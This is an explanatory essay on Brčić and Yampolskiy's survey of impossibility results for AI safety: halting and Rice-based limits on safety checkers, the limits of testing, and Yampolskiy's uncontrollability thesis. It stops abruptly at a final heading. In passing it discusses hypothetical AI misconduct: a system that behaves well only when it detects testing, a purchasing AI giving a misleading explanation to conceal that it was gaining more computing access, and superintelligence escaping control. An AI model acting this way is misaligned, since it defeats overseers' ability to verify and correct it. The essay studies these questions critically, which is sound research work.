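# Mario Brčić on what impossibility results mean for AI safety and alignment

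## Who is Mario Brčić, and what does his survey with Yampolskiy claim?

Mario Brčić is a computer scientist at the University of Zagreb. He works on explainable AI (methods that let people understand a system's decisions), operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling) and AI safety. With Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, he wrote *Impossibility Results in AI* (2023), a survey of theorems about what AI systems and the people trying to control them cannot do. Brčić and Yampolskiy draw on logic, control theory, economics and moral philosophy as well as computer science. They conclude that nobody can give a perfect guarantee that a highly capable AI system is safe.

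In May 2026, the university's Faculty of Electrical Engineering and Computing (FER) listed Brčić as an associate professor in its Department of Applied Computing. He has worked there since 2009 and earned his doctorate in 2015 with a thesis on project scheduling. Many of his papers are still about schedules, power grids and delivery routes. He co-wrote a survey of explainable AI in 2018 and a quantitative study of the AI safety field in 2020. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Brčić also lists himself as managing partner of It From Bit, a strategy consultancy, and principal investigator of VALOR, a 2025–2029 project on the interpretability and value alignment of large language models.

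### What an impossibility theorem is

An impossibility theorem is a proof that, under stated assumptions, a problem cannot be solved or a set of conditions cannot all hold. Fermat's Last Theorem is a familiar example: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting is closer to the survey's concerns and doesn't involve computing. Arrow wanted a method for turning several people's rankings into one collective ranking. Majority voting, the obvious candidate, can fail to produce one. For example, one voter may prefer A to B to C, a second B to C to A, and a third C to A to B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences run in a circle and give no collective ranking.

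Earlier writers had studied such failures one voting method at a time. Arrow instead listed properties that any decent method should have and asked which methods have them all. In their modern form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives them, there are five:

- The method accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
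- If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking agrees.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- When the method compares two options, the only preferences it uses are those between these two.

Arrow proved that with more than two options no method satisfies all five.

Dropping an assumption can completely change the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears choosing a temperature for their porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible, Mama as cold as possible, and Baby likes it warm, with hot as second choice. Each bear has a favourite point on the scale from cold to hot and likes the porridge less the further it is from that point. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and preferences of this shape, majority voting always yields a proper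 ranking. Here warm comes first, hot second and cold last. The theorem doesn't rule this out because the bears don't need a method that can handle every conceivable set of preferences.

Relaxing other assumptions is less attractive. For example, one could keep the other conditions but let collective ties be inconsistent, so that A can tie with B and B with C while A still beats C. Allan Gibbard showed that this adds only oligarchies, in which each member of some group holds a veto.

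The word "impossible" often hides this conditional structure. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on two uses of the word, one for a mathematical proof from specified axioms and the other for "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky admitted that he had always meant the second, but Yampolskiy says he is looking for a mathematical proof.

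Even a valid impossibility proof can mislead. In his essay *Impossibility theorems in AI*, Brčić quotes a warning from the computer scientist Richard Lipton. When somebody proves that no method of type X solves a problem, Lipton says, we should look hard at methods outside X and check whether X really covers all the possible ways to attack the problem. He complains that people who write such proofs are often careless about this. His warning is useful when reading the survey, because its theorems come from many fields and X is different each time.

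### The survey's history and its definitions

Brčić and Yampolskiy posted a first version as a preprint on 1 September 2021, with one theorem of their own, about the explanations AI systems give for their decisions. A revision in February 2022 added two more, about accidental copies of an agent and the limits of self-awareness. The revised abstract also made a bolder claim, calling the whole enterprise "the most prudent approach to long-term AI safety initiatives". *ACM Computing Surveys*, a journal of review articles, published the final text on 25 August 2023. Some bibliographies, including FER's, list it under 2024.

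In *AI and Existential Risk*, the first post of a popular series about the survey, Brčić argues that the danger would come from systems that combine high performance, wide generality and significant agency, by which he means the ability to create and pursue their own goals. He wrote that no such systems existed yet and that they might take a while to arrive. He did not think that narrow systems such as chess programs posed an existential risk, or that ChatGPT did, even when connected to outside tools.

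Brčić and Yampolskiy deliberately keep their definitions informal, at what they call "the level of lawyerese", so that more people can read the survey. They define control as one system's ability to influence another to bring about the first system's desired states of the world. A system is safe if it never leaves its desired set of states. Because they look for worst-case guarantees, they imagine an ideal adversary trying to push it out. A group is aligned if each member does at least as well by working together as it would if some members acted only for themselves. This is broader than the usual meaning in AI safety, where an aligned AI is roughly one that pursues what people intend.

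They also borrow Yampolskiy's four kinds of control. Under explicit control, the AI carries out an order literally. Under implicit control, it first applies common sense to the order, and under aligned control, it also tries to infer what the person meant. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what is best for the person in the long run.

The survey's legalistic wording causes some problems. Brčić and Yampolskiy remark that control is not sufficient for safety, because people often make unsafe choices. That seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with definitions that measure both control and safety against a system's own preferences. Under those definitions, someone who wants a ruinous outcome and reliably brings it about would count as safe. The survey also uses similar words for different things in different fields. "Uncontrollability" appears twice in its main table, once for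 results in control theory about steering a system's internal state, and once for Yampolskiy's much broader claim that people cannot remain safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it.

### Capacity disparity and the five mechanisms

Brčić and Yampolskiy argue that Arrow's theorem and a limit on computer programs both involve capacity disparity, in which something smaller has to capture something larger. For example, a finite set of axioms has to yield infinitely many truths, or finite experience has to pick out one hypothesis among countless candidates. The same idea is part of their definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. A machine with unlimited time and memory could simply search through everything, which they would not call intelligent. In his blog post, Brčić similarly describes AI as a system that adapts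 cleverly although it is small and weak compared with the world around it.

They then sort the theorems by mechanism, meaning how the smaller thing falls short. Of the table's 44 entries, 14 belong to deduction, which covers the limits of proof and computation. Alan Turing's halting problem is the classic example. No program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, one could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Most proofs in this group use some version of this self-reference. The group includes Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result from stopping to almost any question about a program's behaviour.

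Another 13 entries concern induction, the step from observed cases to a general rule. In a puzzle devised by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, every emerald examined so far fits both the rule that emeralds are green and the rule that they are green if examined before 2050 and blue otherwise. Brčić and Yampolskiy treat the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that every learning method performs equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems, as the mathematical form of this puzzle.

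Seven entries fall under indistinguishability, where different inner workings produce exactly the same observations. More data can help with induction, but it never helps with this problem. A man who loses at chess may want to win but play badly, or he may want to lose and choose his moves skilfully to do so. His moves fit both explanations. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a result of this kind about people's preferences, showing that even a rule that favours simple explanations cannot separate what a person wants from how the person plans.

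Tradeoffs arise when several desirable properties cannot be had together, and they have five entries, including Arrow's theorem. The last mechanism, intractability, has four entries and covers cases where a solution exists in principle but needs too much time, memory or computing power. For instance, a shallow neural network can imitate a deep one, but for some tasks the number of parameters it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Brčić and Yampolskiy place the remaining entry, David Wolpert's work on what a device inside the universe can infer about it, under both deduction and induction.

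Brčić and Yampolskiy say in their introduction that capacity disparity "neatly" covers all the theorems, but later they say the theorems are only "mostly" related to it, which is more accurate. The idea suits Turing and Goodman well. It suits Arrow rather poorly, because the problem arises with just three voters and three options, and nothing in that example is large. They argue in defence that no single option can reach the maximum on every criterion at once. This describes a tradeoff fairly, but it stretches the word "capacity" a long way.

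A second axis records where a limit appears. Symbolic entries concern formal mathematical models, and data entries concern systems that learn about the world from observations. Brčić and Yampolskiy intend this axis to help engineers who combine hand-written logic with learned components see which limits apply to which part. They count 12 entries as symbolic, 31 as data and one as both. Learned systems are worse off because undecidability and complexity affect them too, and their data may also fit several incompatible explanations.

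### What the table contains

It would be a mistake to read the table as a list of 44 things that mathematics has ruled out. Brčić and Yampolskiy give each entry a verdict on whether anyone has proved it, with a separate mark for arguments that are not rigorous. Six entries get a "no". Another nine have a written reservation beside the verdict. A few rows show the range:

| Entry | Proven? | The authors' remark |
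|---|---|---|
| Arrow's theorem | Yes | None |
| Goodhart's law | No | None |
| Uninterruptibility | No | Only under limited assumptions |
| Unpredictability of superhuman AI | Yes | "definition of superhuman?" |
| Uncontrollability of AI | Yes | Under degenerate conditions |

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking success once people make it their target. It is a good rule of thumb, but nobody has proved it in general. Uninterruptibility is the claim that under certain conditions people cannot switch off an intelligent agent. Researchers have found both possibilities and impossibilities here, depending on what they assume. Brčić and Yampolskiy added the question mark in the fourth row because they think the proof depends on a definition of superhuman intelligence that it never states, which is a serious gap. Another entry, "free lunches", collects cases where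 extra structure in a problem lets some learning methods do better than others, so it is not an impossibility.

Some of the verdicts changed between versions. In the preprint, the authors marked as unproven Yampolskiy's claim that some decisions of an intelligent system have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. In the journal version, they upgraded it to an "implicit proof sketch", provided that one takes an explanation to be a proof. They also list their own three theorems as proof sketches. So a "yes" can stand for Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which logicians have examined since 1931, or for a page of informal argument in the survey itself. To their credit, the authors are open about this, but a reader can infer very little about the strength of the case from the length of the list.

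### The two main claims

Brčić and Yampolskiy first conclude from these results that absolute guarantees are unattainable for highly capable AI, meaning that nobody will be able to prove that such a system will never leave the set of safe states. They give two reasons. Deductive systems have limits of the kind Turing and Gödel found, and AI systems run in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows, so even a flawless proof about a program would not establish what happens around it. They regard the deductive results as the most damaging in the field. Testing and auditing are still possible, and the limits on uncertain inference are less strict, but such evidence cannot provide certainty.

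Brčić and Yampolskiy also argue that safety researchers should start from the hypothesized limits of AI and work inwards towards present technology, instead of trying to catch up with each new system. They compare this to constraint satisfaction, a kind of search that narrows down the possible answers by ruling out those that break a rule. A sudoku player does this by crossing out numbers well before finding the solution. In the same way, they hope, an impossibility theorem lets researchers discard some proposals for safe AI before settling on a design.

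## Which safety guarantees do the theorems rule out, and which remain?

Turing's halting result leads to a result about safety in a few steps. Suppose there is a universal safety checker, a program that reads any agent's code and correctly reports whether that agent will ever do harm. Let P be any program and x any input.

1. Build an agent that simulates P running on x and does nothing else while the simulation lasts.
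2. Add one instruction at the end: if the simulation finishes, delete a hospital's records.
3. This agent does harm if P halts on x. If P runs forever, it never does.
4. Give the agent's code to the checker. The answer "harmful" means that P halts, and the answer "never harms" means that it doesn't.

The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do, so there is no universal safety checker. Watching the agent run doesn't help, because a simulation that has lasted a billion steps may halt on the next one.

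The agent doesn't need to be intelligent for this to work. For example, P could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To classify this agent correctly, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which states that no such number exists.

### Rice's theorem

The argument hardly depends on what "harm" means. In 1953 Henry Rice proved more generally that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. "Behaviour" means which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and a property is "non-trivial" if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text. For example, a computer can easily check whether a program's description has at most 100 states (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence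 (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*).

The standard proof uses a silent program, which runs forever on every input without producing output. Suppose the silent program lacks the property, and let Q be a program that has it. For any program P and input x, we can construct a new program that first runs P on x and, if that finishes, behaves like Q. If P halts on x, the new program has the property because Q does. If P never halts on x, the new program is silent and lacks the property. An algorithm that decides the property would therefore also decide halting. If the silent program has the property, the same proof works with a Q that lacks it. Safety falls under this second case because the silent program does no harm.

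In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brčić and Yampolskiy treat two results as consequences of Rice's theorem. "Unverifiability" limits how far anyone can verify mathematical proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents. "Uncontainability" is the inability to recognise a superintelligence's intent ahead of time and so stop it from harming people. The second result comes from *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016). They imagine a superintelligence whose program includes every program a universal computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating this superintelligence, which they consider infeasible both in theory and in practice.

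Both names are broader than the results behind them. No guard can correctly predict for every program whether it will cause harm, but disconnecting an AI from the network doesn't require that prediction. Whether people would keep a useful AI disconnected is a serious question, but not one about computability. Similarly, a computer can check a fully formal mathematical proof by confirming that each line follows from earlier ones, even though no algorithm can decide in general whether a proof exists.

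### What a proof can still establish

By Rice's theorem, no checker can be right about every program. A cautious checker is still possible, which approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety and rejects everything else. It will never approve a harmful program, but it will reject some safe ones.

People can also prove things about a particular program. For example, a controller that decides whether a factory press may start might have ten yes-or-no inputs and no memory. There are then only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, and an engineer can check them all. For larger programs, a proof has to use the program's structure. If the last step of an image classifier replaces any number below 0 with 0 and any number above 1 with 1, an engineer can prove without testing any images that its output always lies between 0 and 1.

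The safety of some individual programs can't be proved. Take an agent that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of ordinary mathematics and does harm if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the agent is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem its safety can't be proved from those axioms. There seems to be little reason to build such an agent, though, and an engineer who wants a proof can choose a design that makes one easier.

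Recent work has greatly extended what engineers can prove. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its language model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with Theorem. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs large numbers of unusual inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the small test programs through which OSS-Fuzz tests a library. Claude proved that each one exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. Such an input can be about half a billion bits long, so testing every possible input would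 be infeasible. The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, a small program, checked the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

These are absolute guarantees about a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, a simplified Linux and a single thread of execution. The proofs don't cover other ways of calling the libraries, and Claude could not prove some of Anthropic's targets. A library that always returned the wrong answer could also pass, because the proofs show only that it doesn't crash. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification, and that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing these down. This matters for AI safety because "does no harm", unlike "does not crash", has no precise definition that a proof checker can use. The proofs are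 also about ordinary software, and they establish nothing about how Claude itself behaves.

### Would it help to build only machines that halt?

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the halting argument but propose that developers build AI from components that provably halt, instead of training an arbitrary system and then trying to verify it.

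Many neural networks already halt because they have no loops, so they perform a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stop. If such a network's input has L bits, one could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs. A language model, however, writes piece by piece and might never produce the marker that ends its text, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly can lose the guarantee of halting, and Melo and colleagues propose restoring it with a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state. They also propose adding a judge, a program that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default.

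This is a sensible way to design a system, but guaranteed halting is not enough to make alignment decidable. They write that making halting decidable makes other properties decidable too, including alignment. A counterexample is a program that takes a number n, simulates P for n steps, and does harm if P has stopped by then. It halts on every input, but it is harmless on all inputs only if P never halts, so a checker for programs of this kind would again solve the halting problem. The neural network is checkable because it halts and its inputs have a fixed length.

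Even then, checking may take too long. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2⁸⁰ as a tractable scale, but at a billion cases per second, checking that many would take 38 million years. They mention methods that need less computation, such as the judge, which only has to check the outputs that occur. But this guarantees only that the judge accepts those outputs, and they say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. They also concede that halting doesn't make a system aligned, so the word "resolve" in their title is too strong.

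Gumbau Mezquita, of University Jaume I in Spain, makes a different objection. He grants that exhaustive search can decide the question for one fixed, finite system, though the search may be hopelessly long. But he argues that a guarantee for artificial general intelligence must cover all finite configurations of hardware, and that no algorithm can decide this in general. His proof uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. For any program, one can write a logical sentence that describes a complete run ending in a halt. The sentence is true in some finite world exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that could tell whether an arbitrary sentence is false in every finite world would therefore solve the halting problem.

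The mathematics is sound, but it is less clear that anybody needs a guarantee of this kind. A company's largest data centre limits the size of its configurations, and there are only finitely many cases up to any fixed size. A proof can also cover every size at once, as the argument about the image classifier does. Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't prevent this because, like Rice's, it only rules out a method that works for every sentence.

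Gumbau Mezquita proves a more worrying result about systems that rewrite themselves. For a broad class of rewriting rules, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the rewriting preserves its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status after the next change" instead of to safety itself. A certificate for one version therefore doesn't automatically cover the next, and a system that keeps running while somebody checks the new version acts without a certificate during the check.

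He then concludes that, under these rules, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This doesn't follow, because the theorem concerns all the systems to which a rule might apply, and a particular system may still have a proof. He also points out that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict the permitted changes. The image classifier, for example, could retrain itself every night forever, and its output would stay between 0 and 1 as long as the final step stayed fixed. Alternatively, designers could require the system to attach a proof of safety to every change. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this would block safe changes whose proofs are too long. That limitation seems acceptable, though it could be serious for a system whose main attraction is that it improves itself freely.

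The halting-machine proposal remains viable for bounded systems with a clear specification, but it provides no general method for systems that redesign themselves and no way to decide what to specify.

### Nobody knows the axioms of the physical world

Brčić and Yampolskiy's second reason for denying absolute guarantees is that a proof rests on assumptions, which an engineer has to check against the actual machine and can't just stipulate as in pure mathematics. The factory controller may be correct in all 1,024 cases and still start the press at the wrong moment because a sensor is dirty or a stray particle has flipped a bit in its memory. The engineer can add these faults to the model but cannot prove that the list of possible faults is complete.

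Ignorance about the physical world affects every device, including the ten-input controller, to which Rice's theorem doesn't apply. For any particular AI system, this is arguably a stronger reason to accept the survey's conclusion than the deductive theorems are. But it isn't a theorem, and it applies equally to bridges and lifts, which people use every day without an absolute guarantee.

### Learning from data needs assumptions

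Where proof can't provide certainty about the world, the No Free Lunch theorems also limit what we can learn from experience about whether a system is safe. Suppose a learning program has studied some examples and must now label three new cases as safe (0) or unsafe (1). There are eight possible sets of true labels: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. If the program predicts 000, it gets all three labels right in one of the eight possibilities, two right in three, one right in three and none right in the last. The average is (3 + 6 + 3 + 0) / 8 = 1.5 correct labels. Every other prediction, such as 101, has the same average, so a program that extends the pattern in its examples does no better over the eight possibilities, on average, than one that reverses it.

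The result depends on giving all eight possibilities equal weight, whatever the examples were, which amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. Few people believe this, so the theorems don't rule out successful learning. They do show that a good record on known cases supports a conclusion about new ones only with an assumption about how the two are related, and any guarantee depends on that assumption.

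Watching what people choose is also not enough to learn what they want. Suppose Ana values tea at 5, coffee at 2 and water at 0, and always picks the drink with the highest value. Or suppose she values tea at −5, coffee at −2 and water at 0, and always picks the lowest. Either way, she chooses tea, and coffee if the tea runs out. An agent that maximises a reward makes the same choices in every situation as one that minimises the negative of that reward, so we cannot tell them apart by watching. The two descriptions are also about equally simple, since they differ by little more than a minus sign. This is the basic idea behind Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a preference for simple explanations is not enough to identify what people want.

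The difference matters when a machine acts on what it has learned. If it adopted the second description and tried to maximise Ana's supposed values, it would bring her water, her least favourite drink. The obvious remedy is to assume that people mostly try to get what they want. This is reasonable for drinks but less so for gambling or smoking, where people often choose things they would rather not want. Brčić and Yampolskiy conclude only that some such assumption has to come from outside the data.

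### What 3,000 successful tests would show

Brčić and Yampolskiy hold that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. For example, suppose testers draw 3,000 tasks at random from those the system will face in use, run them independently and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1% and smaller when p is higher. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

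A failure rate of 0.1% would be excellent for many products, but over a million uses it means about 1,000 failures. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million, the testers would need about three million tests without a failure. If one failure could be a catastrophe, testing alone quickly becomes impractical.

The bound also depends on the tests resembling real use. It doesn't cover new kinds of tasks, or an attacker who searches for a request that makes the system fail and sends it thousands of times. Gumbau Mezquita constructs an extreme case in which a changing system is always unsafe despite perfect scores, because it behaves correctly on every test so far and wrongly on everything else. He doesn't suggest that such a system would arise by accident. His construction also assumes that the test cases are fixed in advance. Testing on randomly chosen real tasks would soon expose the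 system if the bad cases were common.

Random drawing stops helping if the system can tell a test from real use. Melo and colleagues mention that a large model might pursue the intended goal during training and a different one after deployment. If a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, 3,000 successes are evidence about its behaviour in tests but give no bound on its behaviour elsewhere, and neither would three million. Testers would have to keep the system from telling the two apart, or find other evidence, for example by examining its internal workings.

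### How much assurance is enough?

At the end of the survey, Brčić and Yampolskiy ask how much probabilistic assurance is enough. They don't answer, and say only that the question resembles Pascal's wager in structure. Blaise Pascal argued that one should bet on God's existence, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss.

Suppose a failure would kill eight billion people. A one-in-a-million chance of failure means 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance means eight. One can compare these numbers with the cost of more testing and with the lives the system might save. If one instead counts the loss as infinite, the expected loss is infinite in both cases, and making the system a thousand times safer appears to achieve nothing. Refusing to build it doesn't clearly help either, since the system might have prevented another catastrophe with an infinite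 loss. Only a risk of exactly zero would then be acceptable. That is close to the complete safety Yampolskiy demands, and he and Brčić argue that nobody can guarantee it.

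## How does the survey relate to Yampolskiy's claim that AI is uncontrollable?

Yampolskiy's demand for complete safety follows from how he states the control problem. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence, and he answers that it can't. He writes that "no such design is possible", meaning that a safe design doesn't exist, not just that engineers may fail to find one.

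Yampolskiy's claim concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can control simpler machines. For example, people can verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program from its source code, and he calls such a program fully controllable, explainable and safe. He also thinks people may keep partial control of more advanced systems in some situations, though he expects this to be insufficient in most of them.

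The uncontrollability thesis is about keeping control, safety and benefit together, so a future in which people are alive and safe but decide nothing would confirm it just as extinction would. Yampolskiy compares a well-meaning superintelligence to the parents of a baby, who look after the baby well but make all the decisions. In an older interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he described people in such a future as "like animals in a zoo".

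### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy illustrates his four kinds of control with a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
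- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym, because it believes that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

He argues that none of these provides both safety and control. The first leaves people in charge, but people give foolish and malicious orders. The last may protect people from their own mistakes, but it puts the machine in charge.

On delegated control, Yampolskiy mainly criticizes Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yampolskiy calls present humanity H0 and the improved version H10000000. The AI would serve the wishes of H10000000, and H0 might find those wishes appalling. He adds that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, because one with the same values would not be very useful. This last argument is weak, because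 a doctor who wants exactly what her patient wants is still useful if she knows more medicine. The worry about H10000000 is better, since there the machine does change what people want and not just how they get it.

Yampolskiy says much less about implicit and aligned control, which he treats as intermediate points that trade safety against control and guarantee neither. They may guarantee neither, but the car that stops on the shoulder is safer than the first car and more obedient than the last. He concedes that a system at a good point between the extremes could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

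### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy's formal proof covers only explicit control, in which an AI carries out every order literally. He models the proof on Gödel's work and the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). If somebody gives such an AI the order "Disobey!", it violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys.

1. If the AI obeys, then it disobeys, because that is what the order demands.
2. If the AI disobeys, it has failed to carry out an order.
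3. Either way there is an order that it doesn't obey, so it is not under complete explicit control.

He distinguishes this from an order to draw a four-sided triangle, which is simply impossible to fulfil. In his paradox, following the order forces the system to break it.

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brčić and Yampolskiy mark this proof as not rigorous. The "degenerate conditions" noted in their table are self-referential orders like this one. They note that the same proof would apply to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and to self-control. Someone who tells herself to disobey herself is in the same position as the AI, though she can still make everyday decisions. They conclude that researchers need to formalise explicit control more carefully, and that any better notion should at least settle whether an agent can control itself. They leave open the status of implicit,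 aligned and delegated control. Yampolskiy co-wrote the survey, so this published assessment is his as much as Brčić's.

A further problem is that the survey defines control as influence towards desired states of the world, and "disobey this order" doesn't pick out any state. "Stop the car" picks out the states in which the car is stationary. "Disobey my next order" also picks out some states, because if the next order is to stop, the car should keep going. But anything that counted as carrying out "disobey this order" would also count as breaking it. Under the survey's definition, as with the request for a four-sided triangle, the AI can't reach the desired state because there isn't one, so its failure doesn't show how much influence the speaker has.

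The proof shows that no machine can literally obey every order, and Yampolskiy claims no more than that at this point. However, a designer could have the machine reject contradictory orders, and the user would lose nothing, because no machine could have carried them out. The proof also doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence. It would work equally well for a voice-controlled lamp, so it can't explain why control should become harder as machines become smarter.

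### Controlling something that nobody can predict or understand

Yampolskiy has better arguments than the paradox. He holds that solving the control problem requires solving several smaller problems that are unsolvable. One of these is predicting what a superintelligence will do. A person who could accurately predict its every decision could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

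Brčić and Yampolskiy object in the survey that this proof leaves room for imperfect predictions that are good enough. An amateur playing chess against a strong program can't predict its moves, or she would play as well as it does, but she can confidently predict that she will lose. She can also predict that it won't move a rook diagonally. Safety often needs only this last kind of prediction, that certain things won't happen. But chess has rules the program can't break, whereas a superintelligence acting in the world would be limited only by the laws of physics and whatever limits its designers had managed to build in.

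Yampolskiy sees a similar limit on explanation. A full record of the computation behind a decision would be accurate, but nobody could follow it, and any summary leaves something out. He and Brčić note that his argument lacks a defined standard for measuring accuracy.

One of the survey's theorems supports Yampolskiy's claim. Brčić and Yampolskiy imagine a system that makes a decision, an explainer that gives a simplified reason, and a verifier who accepts or rejects the decision based on that reason. Suppose a purchasing system picks a supplier and explains that this supplier was the cheapest that could deliver on time. It may really have picked the supplier because the supplier's software gives it access to more computers. Both explanations fit the choice. According to the theorem, a verifier who doesn't see the full computation can't tell such explanations apart, and a dishonest system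 gains more from misleading explanations the better it understands the verifier. The proof is only a sketch. The verifier could also run further checks, such as looking at cases where a different supplier was cheapest, but a system that expected this check could behave well in exactly those cases.

Yampolskiy adds unverifiability, the limit on checking programs that follows from Rice's theorem. He also argues that whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as smart as it is. That controller would then be a superintelligence that also needs control, and so on without end.

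The computer scientists Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, give the natural reply that people design the system and choose its goals, so its intelligence is not a threat as long as it strives only to help them. Yampolskiy regards such replies as opinions and says the burden of proof lies with anyone who believes control is possible. He is right that nobody has proved that it is. But he also quotes Yudkowsky's point that an impossibility claim covers every possible design for a mind, so a single counterexample would refute it.

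Much depends on whether control requires perfect solutions to the smaller problems, and it doesn't seem to. A taxi passenger can't predict each movement of the driver's hands and may not understand the route, but she still gets to the station. The limits do undermine our ability to find out beforehand whether a particular driver is trustworthy. That is a serious problem when we may not recover from the first mistake, but it doesn't show that no trustworthy driver could exist.

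### Does every safe system eventually fail?

Yampolskiy expects that "at best we will end up with a probabilistically safe system", and the survey also leaves room for probabilistic guarantees. But Yampolskiy thinks this isn't enough, because with existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". He also argues that every security system eventually fails.

For example, if a superintelligence had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, independently of earlier years, the chance of avoiding one for 1,000 years would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 10,000 years it would be about 1 in 22,000. Making the annual risk ten times lower only postpones the problem, since the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would then fall to 37% after 10,000 years instead of 1,000.

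The risk may not stay constant, though. If it starts at 0.1% and shrinks by a hundredth of its value every year, the yearly risks add up to only 10%, and the chance that the system never fails is about 90%. Suppose instead that each year's risk is 0.1% divided by the number of the year, so that it is 0.05% in the second year. The yearly risks then add up to infinity, and the system is certain to fail at some point, but it would take more than 10³⁰⁰ years for the chance of failure to reach one half. So a system can be certain to fail eventually without this mattering in practice.

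Yampolskiy could answer that we have little reason to expect the risk to fall. He argues that as a system becomes more capable, it gains autonomy and we lose control over it. Safety patches introduce new weaknesses, and a defender has to find all of them while an attacker needs only one. The system also keeps learning, so the one running today differs slightly from the one people tested last year. Engineers made aircraft safer partly by investigating crashes, but they could not learn this way from an AI failure that caused human extinction.

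These are reasonable grounds for pessimism, but they are predictions about engineering and politics, which the impossibility theorems don't settle. Yampolskiy's conclusion is also more hopeful than his remark about partial safety. He writes that "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts", and continued effort might make the yearly risk fall.

### Should anyone build superintelligence?

In 2022, Yampolskiy recommended more funding for safety research and said people should consider limited moratoriums and partial bans on certain kinds of AI. He also suggested combining many powerful but narrow systems instead of building one that can do everything, hoping to trade some generality for better control.

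Yampolskiy's recent public statements put more weight on not building superintelligence at all. *Superintelligence Will Destroy Humanity*, Holistic News' report on his 2025 interview with the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, puts his message under the heading "Safe AI Does Not Exist". In April 2026, The Singju Post (2026) introduced its transcript of another interview by saying he believes humanity has already lost the battle for control over superintelligence and urges a turn towards narrow AI. In September he told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that it had taken him almost a decade to realise he was not going to control "god-like super machines", which he now regards as common sense. The episode's page, *Don't Build Gods*, describes controllable superintelligence as "a misguided goal".

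Neither the survey nor Brčić's 2023 post *AI and Existential Risk* says whether anyone should build superintelligence. The post is much calmer in tone, and in it Brčić says only that the highly capable, general and agentic systems that worry him can pose existential risks "under certain conditions". He places Yampolskiy with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among people who see AI's high potential without ignoring its dangers. That description is mild, given that Yampolskiy puts the chance of disaster from artificial general intelligence at almost 100%, according to the introduction to the Lex Fridman interview.

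The two positions are compatible. Brčić was writing a short introduction for a general audience, and one can believe both that the risk depends on certain conditions and that companies are about to meet them. Yampolskiy's practical advice also fits Brčić's account well, because a narrow system lacks the generality that Brčić considers necessary for an existential risk.

### A stronger argument from the same definition

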